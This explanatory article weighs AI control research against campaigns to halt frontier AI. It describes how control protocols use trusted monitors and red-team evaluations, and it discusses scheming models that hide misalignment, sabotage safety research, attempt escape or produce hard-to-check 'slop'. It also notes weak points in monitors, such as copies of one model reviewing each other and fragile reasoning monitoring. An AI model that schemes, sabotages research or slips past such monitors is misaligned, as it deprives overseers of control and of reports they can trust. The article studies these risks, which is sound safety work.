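# Whether AI control research competes with advocacy for halting frontier AI development

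## What AI control research is and what a halt would stop

AI control research looks for ways to get useful work out of powerful AI systems without catastrophe, even if those systems are misaligned and try to subvert the safety measures around them. Advocates of a halt want an enforced, normally international, stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Advocates of control research and of a halt mostly share the worry that companies will soon build AIs able to take power from humans without knowing how to give them harmless aims, but they disagree about how to respond. Some halt advocates see control research as a distraction, or as something that makes continued development look acceptable to those who could stop it. Others think the research buys time for a halt, or could produce evidence that persuades governments to impose one.

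### Control and alignment

Redwood Research, the nonprofit that revived the idea of AI control, set out its strategy in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, when GPT-4 was close to the best model available. The strategy addresses scheming, in which an AI hides its misalignment and chooses its actions to gain power later. Developers have two defences against this. Alignment means shaping an AI's aims so that it does not try to subvert its developers, and control means safety measures that prevent catastrophe even if it does try. With both in place, scheming would lead to catastrophe only if both failed. Redwood's researchers thought control deserved at least about as much investment as alignment.

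Redwood Research wants AI developers to treat their own models as a firm that takes security seriously treats its employees. Such a firm assumes that some employees are compromised, because it cannot make sure that none are. It works out what a compromised employee could do and arranges its defences so that even that employee's best plan would probably fail.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, explained how controlling AIs differs from guarding against spies at Google. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee who reviews a sensitive action is probably honest. With copies of a single AI model, probably all of them are scheming or none are, so a second copy is a poor reviewer. The copies would also outnumber the staff. He pictured a company with perhaps 1,000 researchers and 100,000 copies of its newest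 model, each running around 15 times faster than a person. In other respects the developer is better off than Google. Spies can go home and talk to each other unobserved, whereas a developer controls almost everything that enters or leaves an AI. The developer can also put the same model through staged temptations thousands of times, and learn something about every copy from one bad act.

In AI control, a weaker model that the developer trusts checks the stronger model's actions and passes the most suspicious ones to people. The developer also limits what the stronger model can reach and know, and hardens its own ordinary computer security. To test these measures, the developer runs a control evaluation, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for the best strategy the AI could use against them, and the developer estimates how often that strategy would end in disaster. This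 evaluation measures what a model is able to do, which is easier to test than alignment because a scheming model would behave well for as long as it thought someone was checking. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, was first author of the paper in which the group tested the method on programming tasks.

Redwood Research counts catching an AI in the act of misbehaving as a success for the control strategy, because the misalignment would then be obvious and a shutdown far more likely. That prediction matters a good deal to the dispute with halt advocates, but control evaluations can't test it because it concerns how companies and governments would behave.

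### The limits Redwood concedes

Redwood's researchers say their approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". Humans and trusted weaker models check the strongest model, and if it becomes too much more capable than they are, both the checks and the tests of those checks fail. The researchers write that developers will then need something else, most obviously alignment.

AI control research targets early transformative AI, meaning the first AI systems, roughly at human level, that can greatly speed up research, including safety research. Redwood Research calls such systems "transformatively useful", which it defines as able to substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, perhaps by making research thirty times faster. An AI that can plan, write software and understand its own situation well enough to transform research could probably also survive and gather power by itself, so early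 transformative AI will probably be very dangerous without countermeasures. Redwood nonetheless expects it to arrive before AI that nobody can control. This holds only if the early systems are not wildly superhuman at a few things, above all hacking, persuasion and manipulating scientific results. Redwood uses "wildly superhuman" to mean able to do what a human team could not do, or could not understand, even with months to work on it.

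The support for this last step is weaker than for the rest. The researchers admit that they find it hard to justify briefly and that their optimism comes mostly from thinking through many cases. If a control evaluation yielded an estimate below 1% for the chance of catastrophe with a scheming AI, they would put the true figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed an attack or the model may have sabotaged the measurement. This range assumes the AI is scheming, so the overall risk is lower, but it is still high for a system that has passed its test.

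Time is the other constraint, because a company that builds as fast as it can might go from early transformative AI to uncontrollable AI in less than a year. Redwood Research expects the leading developers to be one to three years ahead of less careful rivals, and hopes they will use that lead to put off building uncontrollable AI for as long as possible. It thinks they could wait because a more powerful AI would save them little time. Suppose control measures take three months to set up, and making all earlier human safety work obsolete would take 30 years of research at the normal pace. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would finish in 15 months, including setup. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times would need only a few days after the same three-month setup, so the developer would save about a year by accepting a far more dangerous system. Redwood's researchers do want someone to eventually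 build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, but they think it could wait for decades.

Shlegeris describes AI control as harm reduction. He told 80,000 Hours that if regulators kept companies from doing dangerous things, it would be nice not to have to rely on control. He took it up because he expects companies to be rushed and to keep using their models even if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the models are scheming. He also thinks that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would remove most of the problem, but that companies have the time or appetite for far fewer of them than he once assumed.

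### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a possible ban article by article. Four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders spent years on alignment research, wrote it in November 2025. Two of those leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

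The draft agreement would ban the development of superintelligence, and it sets low limits on training because nobody knows how much would produce it. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using it, but nobody could train a similar model from scratch. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft also forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Limits on computing power alone would not work for long, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, but not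 narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

The ban would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues don't specify exact conditions for lifting it, but they suggest that the alignment field should first have a several-year record of solving its problems, and that there should be an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The parties would review the agreement every three years, and a state could leave with 12 months' notice.

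Enforcement would focus mainly on chips, which are easier to find than software. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A technical body would track chips, and members could demand inspections at short notice. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, signatories could impose trade restrictions and sanctions and, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. MIRI would place these attacks under the council's review.

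This is an early halt, meaning it would begin before early transformative AI exists. Its drafters want it to start then because limits on training would no longer be enough once an AI can automate AI research. A late halt would begin after early transformative AI exists but before superintelligence. The drafters doubt that control could make a late halt safe, because they think it unlikely on its face that developers could get useful work out of misaligned early systems.

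MIRI has not softened its position since. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July, again acknowledging that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI proposes to build up to it in stages, starting with domestic chip tracking and limited exchanges of information between the US and China. Soares went further in an October 2026 interview. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI altogether and researchers to turn to specialised systems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

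### The broader campaigns

The shortest and most widely supported demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The institute is a think tank and campaigning organisation founded in 2014. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories, along with the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement had over 50,000 signatures in autumn 2025, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and 71,390 by late July 2026.

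The statement is so short that it can be read in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement also prohibits much less than MIRI would. A company could build early transformative AI and still comply, so someone who favours a late halt could sign it. In principle, a control researcher could too.

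In September 2026 the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), went further in *Statement*, calling on every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems improving AI systems. Such a halt comes much closer to the activity that control researchers want to make safe. Redwood's plan depends on AIs doing research at great speed, and the halt might forbid much of that work, depending on where regulators drew the line between safety research and capabilities research.

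PauseAI, a protest movement, asks for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Under its proposal (PauseAI, 2024), an international agency would approve large training runs and deployments, and no one could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. The pause would become permanent if alignment proved unsolvable. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the proposal's markers for the GPT-4 limit, so the original wording would now set that limit well behind the frontier. In November 2026, PauseAI's British branch led hundreds of people through London to call for a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The same month, another group, Stop The AI Race, founded by Michaël Trazzi, brought about 150 protesters to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a treaty between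 the United States and China, as enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reported.

ControlAI, despite its name, is a campaign group and does no control research. In September, its founder's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that could move them to act.

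### Halts, company pauses and slowdowns

A halt binds every developer, whereas a company pause is a temporary stop that one developer imposes on its own training or deployment while its rivals continue. One of the San Francisco protesters gave the usual objection to pausing alone, which is that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a pause by the whole United States might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might provide perhaps a couple of years.

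Halts also differ in what starts and ends them. A conditional halt starts or ends when stated evidence about danger or safety appears. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI would all stop development first and let it resume once there is good evidence of safety. A government could instead make the start conditional, and stop development when, say, a developer catches its model scheming. Redwood hopes that such a discovery would lead to a shutdown, which is close to this kind of halt, although its researchers were predicting a reaction and had not drafted a rule.

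A slowdown is weaker than any of these, since development continues at a lower speed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in September 2026. Aguirre welcomed such calls and said that the urgency required practical solutions, while President Trump, at the same meeting, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued for slowing down in lectures that November, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. His slowdown would therefore prepare for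 a late halt if one proved necessary.

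## What it would mean for control and a halt to compete

Control research and a halt could compete in four ways. They could draw on the same people and money, or on the same political support. Control could prevent the incidents that would persuade governments to halt. And the success of either one could make the other less valuable. Evidence that they compete in one of these ways does not show that they compete in the others, where they may even help each other.

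### People and money

MIRI chose advocacy over research for its own staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people at AI safety organisations, lists it as a research group of 10 that closed in 2024 and an advocacy group of 5 that opened the same year. Individuals also choose between kinds of work. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, alignment researcher Mark Xu guessed that about half of his readers should end up working on control. In the discussion that followed, one defender of control work said they had seriously considered trying to stop companies from building catastrophically dangerous AI instead.

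Few people work on either control research or advocacy for a halt. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. It lists only two organisations under AI control, Redwood Research with 10 staff and Luthien with 1. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI had 35 staff between them. These are rough estimates based on the organisations' websites, and a researcher at one listed group replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. The count also omits people who do control work inside AI companies. *ControlConf 2026* (2026) reports that 200 people attended a control conference that Redwood held in April 2026 with FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, although some worked on policy.

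Research has far more money than advocacy. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an appeal to donors, reports that FAR.AI raised over $30 million in a year and MATS, a research fellowship, raised nearly $40 million. It also says that the biggest AI safety group free to lobby without limit, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising appeal for PauseAI, gives a projected annual budget of $440,000 and a staff of three (the count above gives PauseAI 20, perhaps because it includes branches elsewhere). These figures don't show that control takes money from advocacy for a halt, because neither research sum was for control alone and the CAIS Action Fund does not list a halt among its four priorities.

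Much of the research money could not move to lobbying. American charities can do only limited lobbying, and most private foundations cannot give much to the groups that lobby freely. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* thought this legal barrier explained less than it seemed to. In the commenter's view, foundations could fund MIRI and PauseAI, which are charities, and most such groups are short of money because the big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk. If that is right, cutting control research would do little for halt campaigns, since the same funders would probably choose other research. Control and a halt compete for money mainly where a donor is willing to support either. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) describes one such donor, who chose policy and advocacy because they were much more neglected than technical research.

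Even when control research and advocacy for a halt compete for staff, the side that loses a researcher may benefit from that researcher's work. For example, a researcher might turn down a job at PauseAI, join Redwood and catch a model sabotaging its developer's work. PauseAI would miss out on a hire but gain evidence for a halt that it could not have produced itself.

### Political support and evidence

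Legislators have limited time for AI, and some may want to hear that a problem is being dealt with. Replying to Xu's post, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, argued that better control makes AI more useful commercially, which speeds up the race between developers and makes a pause harder to get. Greenblatt answered that the control research he favoured was unlikely to be worth much commercially. He thought that pausing "at the brink", when AI is about to become much more dangerous, would cost more and be harder to coordinate than pausing today, because more developers would be close behind and would have more to gain from continuing. But he thought it might also be far easier to argue for, which offers some reassurance to people who want a late halt but little to those who want an early one.

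Control and a halt can compete for political support even if they complement each other as plans. Suppose a legislature requires control evaluations and its members then feel that they have dealt with AI. Campaigners for a halt would lose votes. But if the law works, people would also be more likely to survive the years before a late halt, which would make such a halt more valuable if it could still be achieved.

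Control could also compete with a halt in a narrower way, by reducing the evidence that would persuade people to support one. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that control would mostly stop AIs that society would have stopped anyway, and would prevent the alarming incidents that came with stopping them. Greenblatt replied that looking for misbehaviour makes it more likely that someone finds evidence of misalignment. The dispute matters only if more evidence would change what people do. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the existing arguments for an immediate halt are strong, but many people are waiting for more evidence. Preventing an incident would not reduce support among people who are already persuaded, but it could delay the support they need from those who are waiting.

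Control might also help the case for a halt. If control measures stop a model before it escapes, the public won't see the damage it would have done. But the engineers who stopped it could tell legislators what they saw, if their company let them, and might be more convincing than campaigners. A halt could then gain political support even though the public saw no damage.

### Why the timing of a halt matters

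Whether control and a halt compete as plans depends mostly on when the halt begins. Control is less valuable if the halt comes early, because there would be few dangerous systems to control, and more valuable if it comes late, because people would have to survive early transformative AI before they could benefit from the halt.

In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025), one critic of control research doubted that control would reduce the risk much without a pause on superintelligence, and wanted its advocates to say plainly that they were also seeking a pause. A defender replied that Redwood had never proposed control as the only plan, and had told companies to be very wary of building AI that could easily destroy humanity. This only partly met the critic's request, because advice to companies is much weaker than an enforced halt.

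Control researchers and campaigners for a halt would share some political interests even if the halt came early. Both would benefit, for example, from a law requiring companies to report their AIs' escape attempts, because researchers would learn which control measures had failed and campaigners would learn how often such attempts occurred.

### The toy model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger comes from AI more powerful than the systems that control is meant for. He divided the future into a phase of early transformative AI and a later phase of superintelligence. A commenter who liked this model added numerical estimates to it.

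The commenter assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe in the early phase and 99% in the later one. The early figure is within the 2% to 20% range that Wentworth had called sensible for successful scheming by early AI. People must survive both phases, so their overall chance is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter then supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would halve the early risk to 5%, while spending the same amount on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%. Each change roughly doubles the odds of surviving its phase, but control raises overall survival to 0.95%, while alignment work raises it to 1.8%.

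The commenter concluded that control and alignment work both deserve billions. By the commenter's estimates, spending $1 billion on control would raise the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. For about eight billion people, that is four million lives saved on average, which is cheap at $250 each. But the same money spent on alignment would gain 18 times as much, so if only $1 billion is available, the commenter's estimates support Wentworth's position.

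Neither of them included a halt. The extension below is this reference's own illustration. Its inputs are assumptions, so it can show how the answer depends on them but not what the real risks are. In it, r₁ is the early risk, r₂ is the later risk, and h is the chance of a halt. A halt is assumed to be completely safe once it begins.

With a late halt, people must first survive the early phase. After that they are safe if the halt happens, and face the later risk if it does not:

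survival = (1 − r₁) × [h + (1 − h)(1 − r₂)]

With an early halt, people avoid both risks if it happens and face both if it does not:

survival = h + (1 − h)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

The table applies these formulas to the same control work, which cuts the early risk from 10% to 5%. The last column shows how many percentage points the chance of a halt would have to fall to cancel the benefit.

| Later risk | Chance of a halt | Survival without the control work | Survival with it | Gain in points | Fall in h that cancels the gain |
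|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 0.90% | 0.95% | 0.05 | Not applicable |
| 99% | 30%, late | 27.6% | 29.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 30%, early | 30.630% | 30.665% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20% | None | 72% | 76% | 4.0 | Not applicable |
| 20% | 30%, late | 77.4% | 81.7% | 4.3 | 22.6 |
| 20% | 30%, early | 80.4% | 83.2% | 2.8 | 11.7 |

If the later risk is 99%, a 30% chance of a late halt makes control work about 30 times as valuable as it would be with no halt. This is because the people whom control saves in the early phase would otherwise have only a 1% chance of surviving the later one, and the possible halt raises that to about 31%. A 30% chance of an early halt instead reduces the value of control by 30%, because control isn't needed if that halt happens.

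The late halt also reverses the comparison between control and alignment. Control adds 1.5 percentage points of survival, whereas cutting the later risk from 99% to 98% adds only 0.6, because a halt already protects people from that risk in 30% of cases. Control adds more than alignment once the chance of a late halt passes about 15%. On these numbers, then, Wentworth's ranking depends on a halt being unlikely.

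### How much harm to a halt would cancel the benefit

Control could still do net harm if it made a halt less likely. In the late-halt case, halving the early risk raises the chance of surviving the early phase from 90% to 95%. A drop in the chance of a halt from 30% to about 28.4% would cancel that gain, because it would lower the chance of getting past the later danger from 30.7% to 29.1%. Control work therefore does net harm if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

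That is a small margin, and nobody can measure the chance of an international halt to within two points. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal has good reason to value control if a late halt is possible, and to worry about anything that makes the halt less likely.

Someone less pessimistic about the later risk can accept a much larger drop in the chance of a late halt. If that risk is 20%, control could lower the chance from 30% to about 7% before it did net harm. At that level of risk, most people would survive superintelligence without a halt, so losing one does less harm. Two people can therefore agree on how much control research reduces the chance of a halt and still disagree about whether to do it.

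If the halt would come early and the later risk is 99%, reducing the chance of that halt by about 0.035 percentage points, or roughly one in 2,800, is enough to cancel the benefit of control research. On these assumptions, any larger reduction would mean the research did more harm than good. The model does not show that control research reduces the chance of a halt. If the research made an early halt even slightly more likely, for instance by producing alarming evidence, this could easily be worth more than its direct effect on safety.

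The formulas also show when money would do more good in a halt campaign than in control. In the late-halt case, a billion dollars would do so if it raised the chance of a halt by more than about 1.7 percentage points. In the early-halt case, the threshold is only 0.035 points. These comparisons are far outside anyone's experience, since PauseAI's fundraising goal for 2026 was $1 million, a thousandth of the sum in the model. The first few million dollars of a campaign might achieve much more per dollar than the last few, or might achieve nothing until the campaign reaches some size.

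### What the model leaves out

A real halt might come early or late, and nobody knows which. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an early halt and, if that fails, a 15% chance of a late one. If the later risk is 99%, the control work adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a late halt. So someone who mainly hopes for an early halt can still have reason to value control if they think a late halt is possible.

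The assumption that a halt is completely safe matters more for a late halt, because early transformative AI would already exist. Unless governments shut it down, developers would need to keep it under control throughout the halt. The model counts the early risk once, however long the halt lasts. Over decades that risk might be much higher than 10%, which would make the halt less safe and control more important. Either kind of halt could also collapse, or end before anyone had solved alignment, and people would then face the later risk.

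Developers might also respond to better control by taking more risks. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* gives two reasons for control, which are to let developers use models that aren't sufficiently aligned and to add a safeguard in case a model is less aligned than they think. It is reasonable to assume that control halves the early risk when it is an extra safeguard on a model the developer would have used anyway. If the developer uses a more dangerous model because of control, the early risk might fall by less than half, or even rise.

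Control may also change the later risk, which the model holds fixed. Replying to Wentworth, Shlegeris counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, although most of the field's work so far had been on preventing catastrophes. If control halved the early risk and that research also cut the later risk from 99% to 98%, survival without a halt would rise from 0.9% to 1.9%, 20 times the gain from halving the early risk alone. One commenter objected that developers would use the same techniques to reach superintelligence faster, perhaps before alignment research could catch up. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options in that period, but did not claim it was wrong. Faster progress would also leave governments less time to agree on a late halt, so research that lowers r₂ could also lower h.

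## Whether control research draws effort from more important work

Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) argues that control researchers are working on a minor part of the danger. He objects to their choice of technical problem. His argument is relevant to advocacy for a halt only if people and money leaving control research would go to that advocacy, and he did not say they would.

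### Wentworth's argument

Control researchers had mostly accepted that their research deals only with scheming, and only in early transformative AI. Wentworth thinks this leaves out most of the danger, because he expects superintelligence to kill people or permanently disempower them unless someone first solves hard technical problems. Early systems matter mainly because developers hope to use them to solve those problems. An early system could therefore lead to disaster without attacking anyone, if it gave its developers a solution that didn't work.

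Wentworth thinks the most likely route to catastrophe starts with a company building early transformative AI and its alignment team asking the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team has only worked on near-term models and doesn't notice. The company concludes that it has solved the problem, lets its AIs improve themselves, and learns too late that it was mistaken. The AI need not be scheming at any point, so someone could test it for scheming and correctly find none, and its research would still be wrong.

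Wentworth lists seven variants of this story. In three of them, the company is at fault. Its leaders never ask the alignment team to work on the problem, or they want the team only for show, or the organisation implements a good solution badly. In the other four, researchers mislead themselves. They might, for example, ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal and receive reassuring arguments with fatal gaps, because arguments that sound good to them are easier to find than a real solution.

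Wentworth's first premise describes the field less accurately than it once did. According to *ControlConf 2026*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research spoke about controlling AIs that aren't schemers, including "fitness seekers", his term for AIs that mostly care about scoring well on the task in front of them. They could cause a catastrophe by, for example, doing sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check, which is close to what Wentworth fears. But the standard control evaluations still target schemers. OpenAI told the conference that it had found other misbehaviour but no scheming when monitoring its own coding agents. That fits Wentworth's view that scheming isn't the main problem, although a capable schemer is what a monitor would be most likely to miss.

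Shlegeris mildly disputed the second premise. He thinks control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he conceded that the term was vague.

### Why alignment research is hard to check

Researchers can't safely test an alignment method on a superintelligence the way a chemist tests a drug on cells before giving it to a patient, because building the superintelligence would risk the disaster that the method should prevent. They therefore have to judge much of the work by whether the argument for it seems right, in a field they don't yet understand well.

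One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that this would matter, because if AIs were solving old puzzles in physics and biology and making predictions that came true, people would know that they could produce more than slop. Wentworth replied that he expected the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in those fields and produce slop in alignment. Developers train models partly by rewarding the answers that evaluators score highly. Where evaluators can't easily check an answer, they have predictable biases, and an answer that exploits them can outscore a correct one. He said the pattern was already visible, since AI did its most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest.

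Another commenter argued that an AI as good at alignment research as he was would be able to recognize when it was writing slop. Wentworth answered that it would also need a reason to stop writing it. A language model that can reproduce a good researcher's work can also reproduce a poor researcher's, and its training won't necessarily lead it to produce the good work.

Shlegeris thought simple checks would catch a good deal. If people worry that an AI will sometimes lie about a calculation, they can ask it the same question in different forms, demand its reasoning each time and compare the answers. Even a brilliant liar would struggle to give matching false explanations. Wentworth objected that the likely errors would match anyway. The AI might make the most natural mistake for that kind of problem, or repeat a false belief that most experts hold because its evaluators had rewarded it for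 agreeing with experts. He argued that solving this would take more than repeated questioning, but did not claim it was impossible.

Recent experiments fit his distinction between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether its Claude models could contribute to research on supervising AIs smarter than people. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Claude closed 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers had closed 23% in seven. But the methods did not carry over to full-scale commercial models, and the task suited automation unusually well because it had an objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

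Arcadia Impact reported a less favourable result in October in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026). Its alignment team built a system to speed up its own research and found that it wasn't valuable for that, though it did reveal some of the ways automated alignment research goes wrong. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute also urged caution in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2026). The team accepts that AI agents may help to align superintelligence but argues that automating alignment research is harder than people suppose.

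### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he did not think it showed that control should receive less than about 20% of safety research. In his view, preventing early systems from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale is good in almost any scenario, and sceptics must show that people can safely ignore the problem. He had not justified a numerical estimate in detail because it would depend on complicated forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence that they couldn't control and would not otherwise have built.

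About eight months later, Wentworth added a comment to correct the impression that he owed Shlegeris an answer. He wrote that they had found their real disagreement but neither had argued it. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth didn't mind leaving it there, because he thought not every debate was worth having.

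They came closest to that debate in a shorter exchange under the post. A defender of control said Wentworth's position seemed to depend on it not mattering whether huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming. Wentworth said he was relying on several possibilities, any of which would make scheming a lesser problem. The critical systems might arrive before there were many AIs that clever. Reading an AI's written reasoning might still expose a plot. Scheming might not arise by default, or might fail because the AIs didn't cooperate, or the future might be too strange for this scenario to apply.

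Of these, the hope about written reasoning looks weaker than it did. Bowen Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, warned at the 2026 control conference that monitoring written reasoning is fragile, and another speaker said many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if developers could no longer do it. The rest are still guesses about systems that no one has studied.

Even if slop is the larger problem, scheming could make it harder to solve, because researchers would have to look for both honest and deliberate mistakes. Suppose an honest AI's alignment research has a 90% chance of being fatally wrong, and scheming separately has a 20% chance of ruining it. The research then succeeds 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8), and removing the scheming raises this to 10%. If better methods of checking cut the chance of an honest error to 50%, the research succeeds 40% of the time with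 scheming and 50% without it, so control adds ten percentage points instead of two. With these invented figures, work on checking deserves priority, as Wentworth would say, but progress on it also makes control more valuable.

His argument is also little help in judging whether the field now has too many control researchers. A fifth of the field's staff in 2025 would have been about 220 people, and the two organisations devoted to control had 11. Even with the dedicated teams that *ControlConf 2026* mentions at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, control probably had well under a fifth of the staff. Someone could therefore accept that scheming is a small part of the danger and still think that more people should work on control.

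Some of the effort would also help alignment. Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* points out that both fields use studies of how models work inside, methods of supervising them, and models deliberately made deceptive for research. He also thinks outsiders can judge control more easily, because a good control proposal comes with an argument that might convince established security professionals, whereas alignment has no comparable profession to vouch for a proposal.

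### Whether controlled AI could solve alignment

Yudkowsky has often said that AI can't do people's "alignment homework" for them, partly because AI may improve too quickly. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself, and warns against relying on AI to stay near human level. If AI passed through that level in days, controlled AIs would have little time to do research. Redwood answers that developers could choose to wait at that level, which assumes that they would notice reaching it and that competitors would let them stop.

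In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that people can't all retreat to solving only safe, weak problems, and that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. Wentworth fears that researchers will accept a bad solution, whereas Yudkowsky's concern is that they won't get a second chance if they do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) concludes that governments need to halt development. Those who drafted MIRI's agreement doubted that misaligned early systems would do any useful work.

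The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he argues that it is crucial to direct the labour of frontier AIs towards safety rather than towards making AI more capable. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he gives a reason to expect this to work. If human researchers could in principle have solved alignment all the way up to superintelligence, then AIs at least as good as those researchers could solve it too, because they would add more of the same labour. They would also work faster, and people would need to do only enough alignment work to build the first such AI safely.

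Carlsmith says that AI labour will be enough to do the alignment homework if human labour would have been. A sceptical answer to the question *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* holds that AI can do it only if people are already in a position to do it without AI. Both could be right, and the disagreement would then be about whether people are in that position and, if not, what they lack. If they lack only time, fast AI researchers could supply the equivalent of decades. If they lack the ability to tell a correct solution from a persuasive one, more research of the same kind would leave them with more proposals that they couldn't judge.

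Carlsmith would address this by starting with research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. AIs would do much of that work first, and its results would help people automate the more conceptual work safely. The Claude experiment is mildly encouraging about the first stage but provides very little evidence about the second, where Wentworth expects the trouble.

Defenders of control also set a lower target than Wentworth does. In the discussion of his post, one of them described an "exit plan" in which people use controlled AIs to build successors that are trustworthy and capable enough to take over all safety research, but not superintelligent. People could then relax their controls, and the successors would deal with superintelligence. Another commenter thought that building AIs at least as trustworthy as humans was notably easier than aligning superintelligence directly.

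Wentworth had already replied in the post that if several generations of AI come before superintelligence, each has to do more than avoid killing people. It also has to get the next generation to do sound alignment work. A critic of the exit plan also remained nervous about the point at which people stop monitoring, because the methods that would best justify trusting AI without monitoring had the most unanswered research questions.

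Estimates of how much all this could achieve vary widely. In another online exchange, one participant guessed that a large amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The other replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together and developers would make mistakes in carrying them out. Neither had data, and the only experiments so far involve systems and tasks that are much easier to check than the ones they had in mind.

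### Whether it would speed up capabilities as much as safety

Companies would also use controlled AIs to make AI more capable, an objection that Shlegeris did not rebut. One critic of control argued that if safety researchers and capabilities researchers both work ten times faster, alignment is no more likely to be finished first.

Another defender of control replied that getting more useful work out of AIs that aren't scheming helps both safety and capabilities research, but getting honest work out of schemers helps capabilities research only to the extent that they would otherwise have sabotaged it. If schemers would mainly have sabotaged safety research, then stopping them mainly helps safety.

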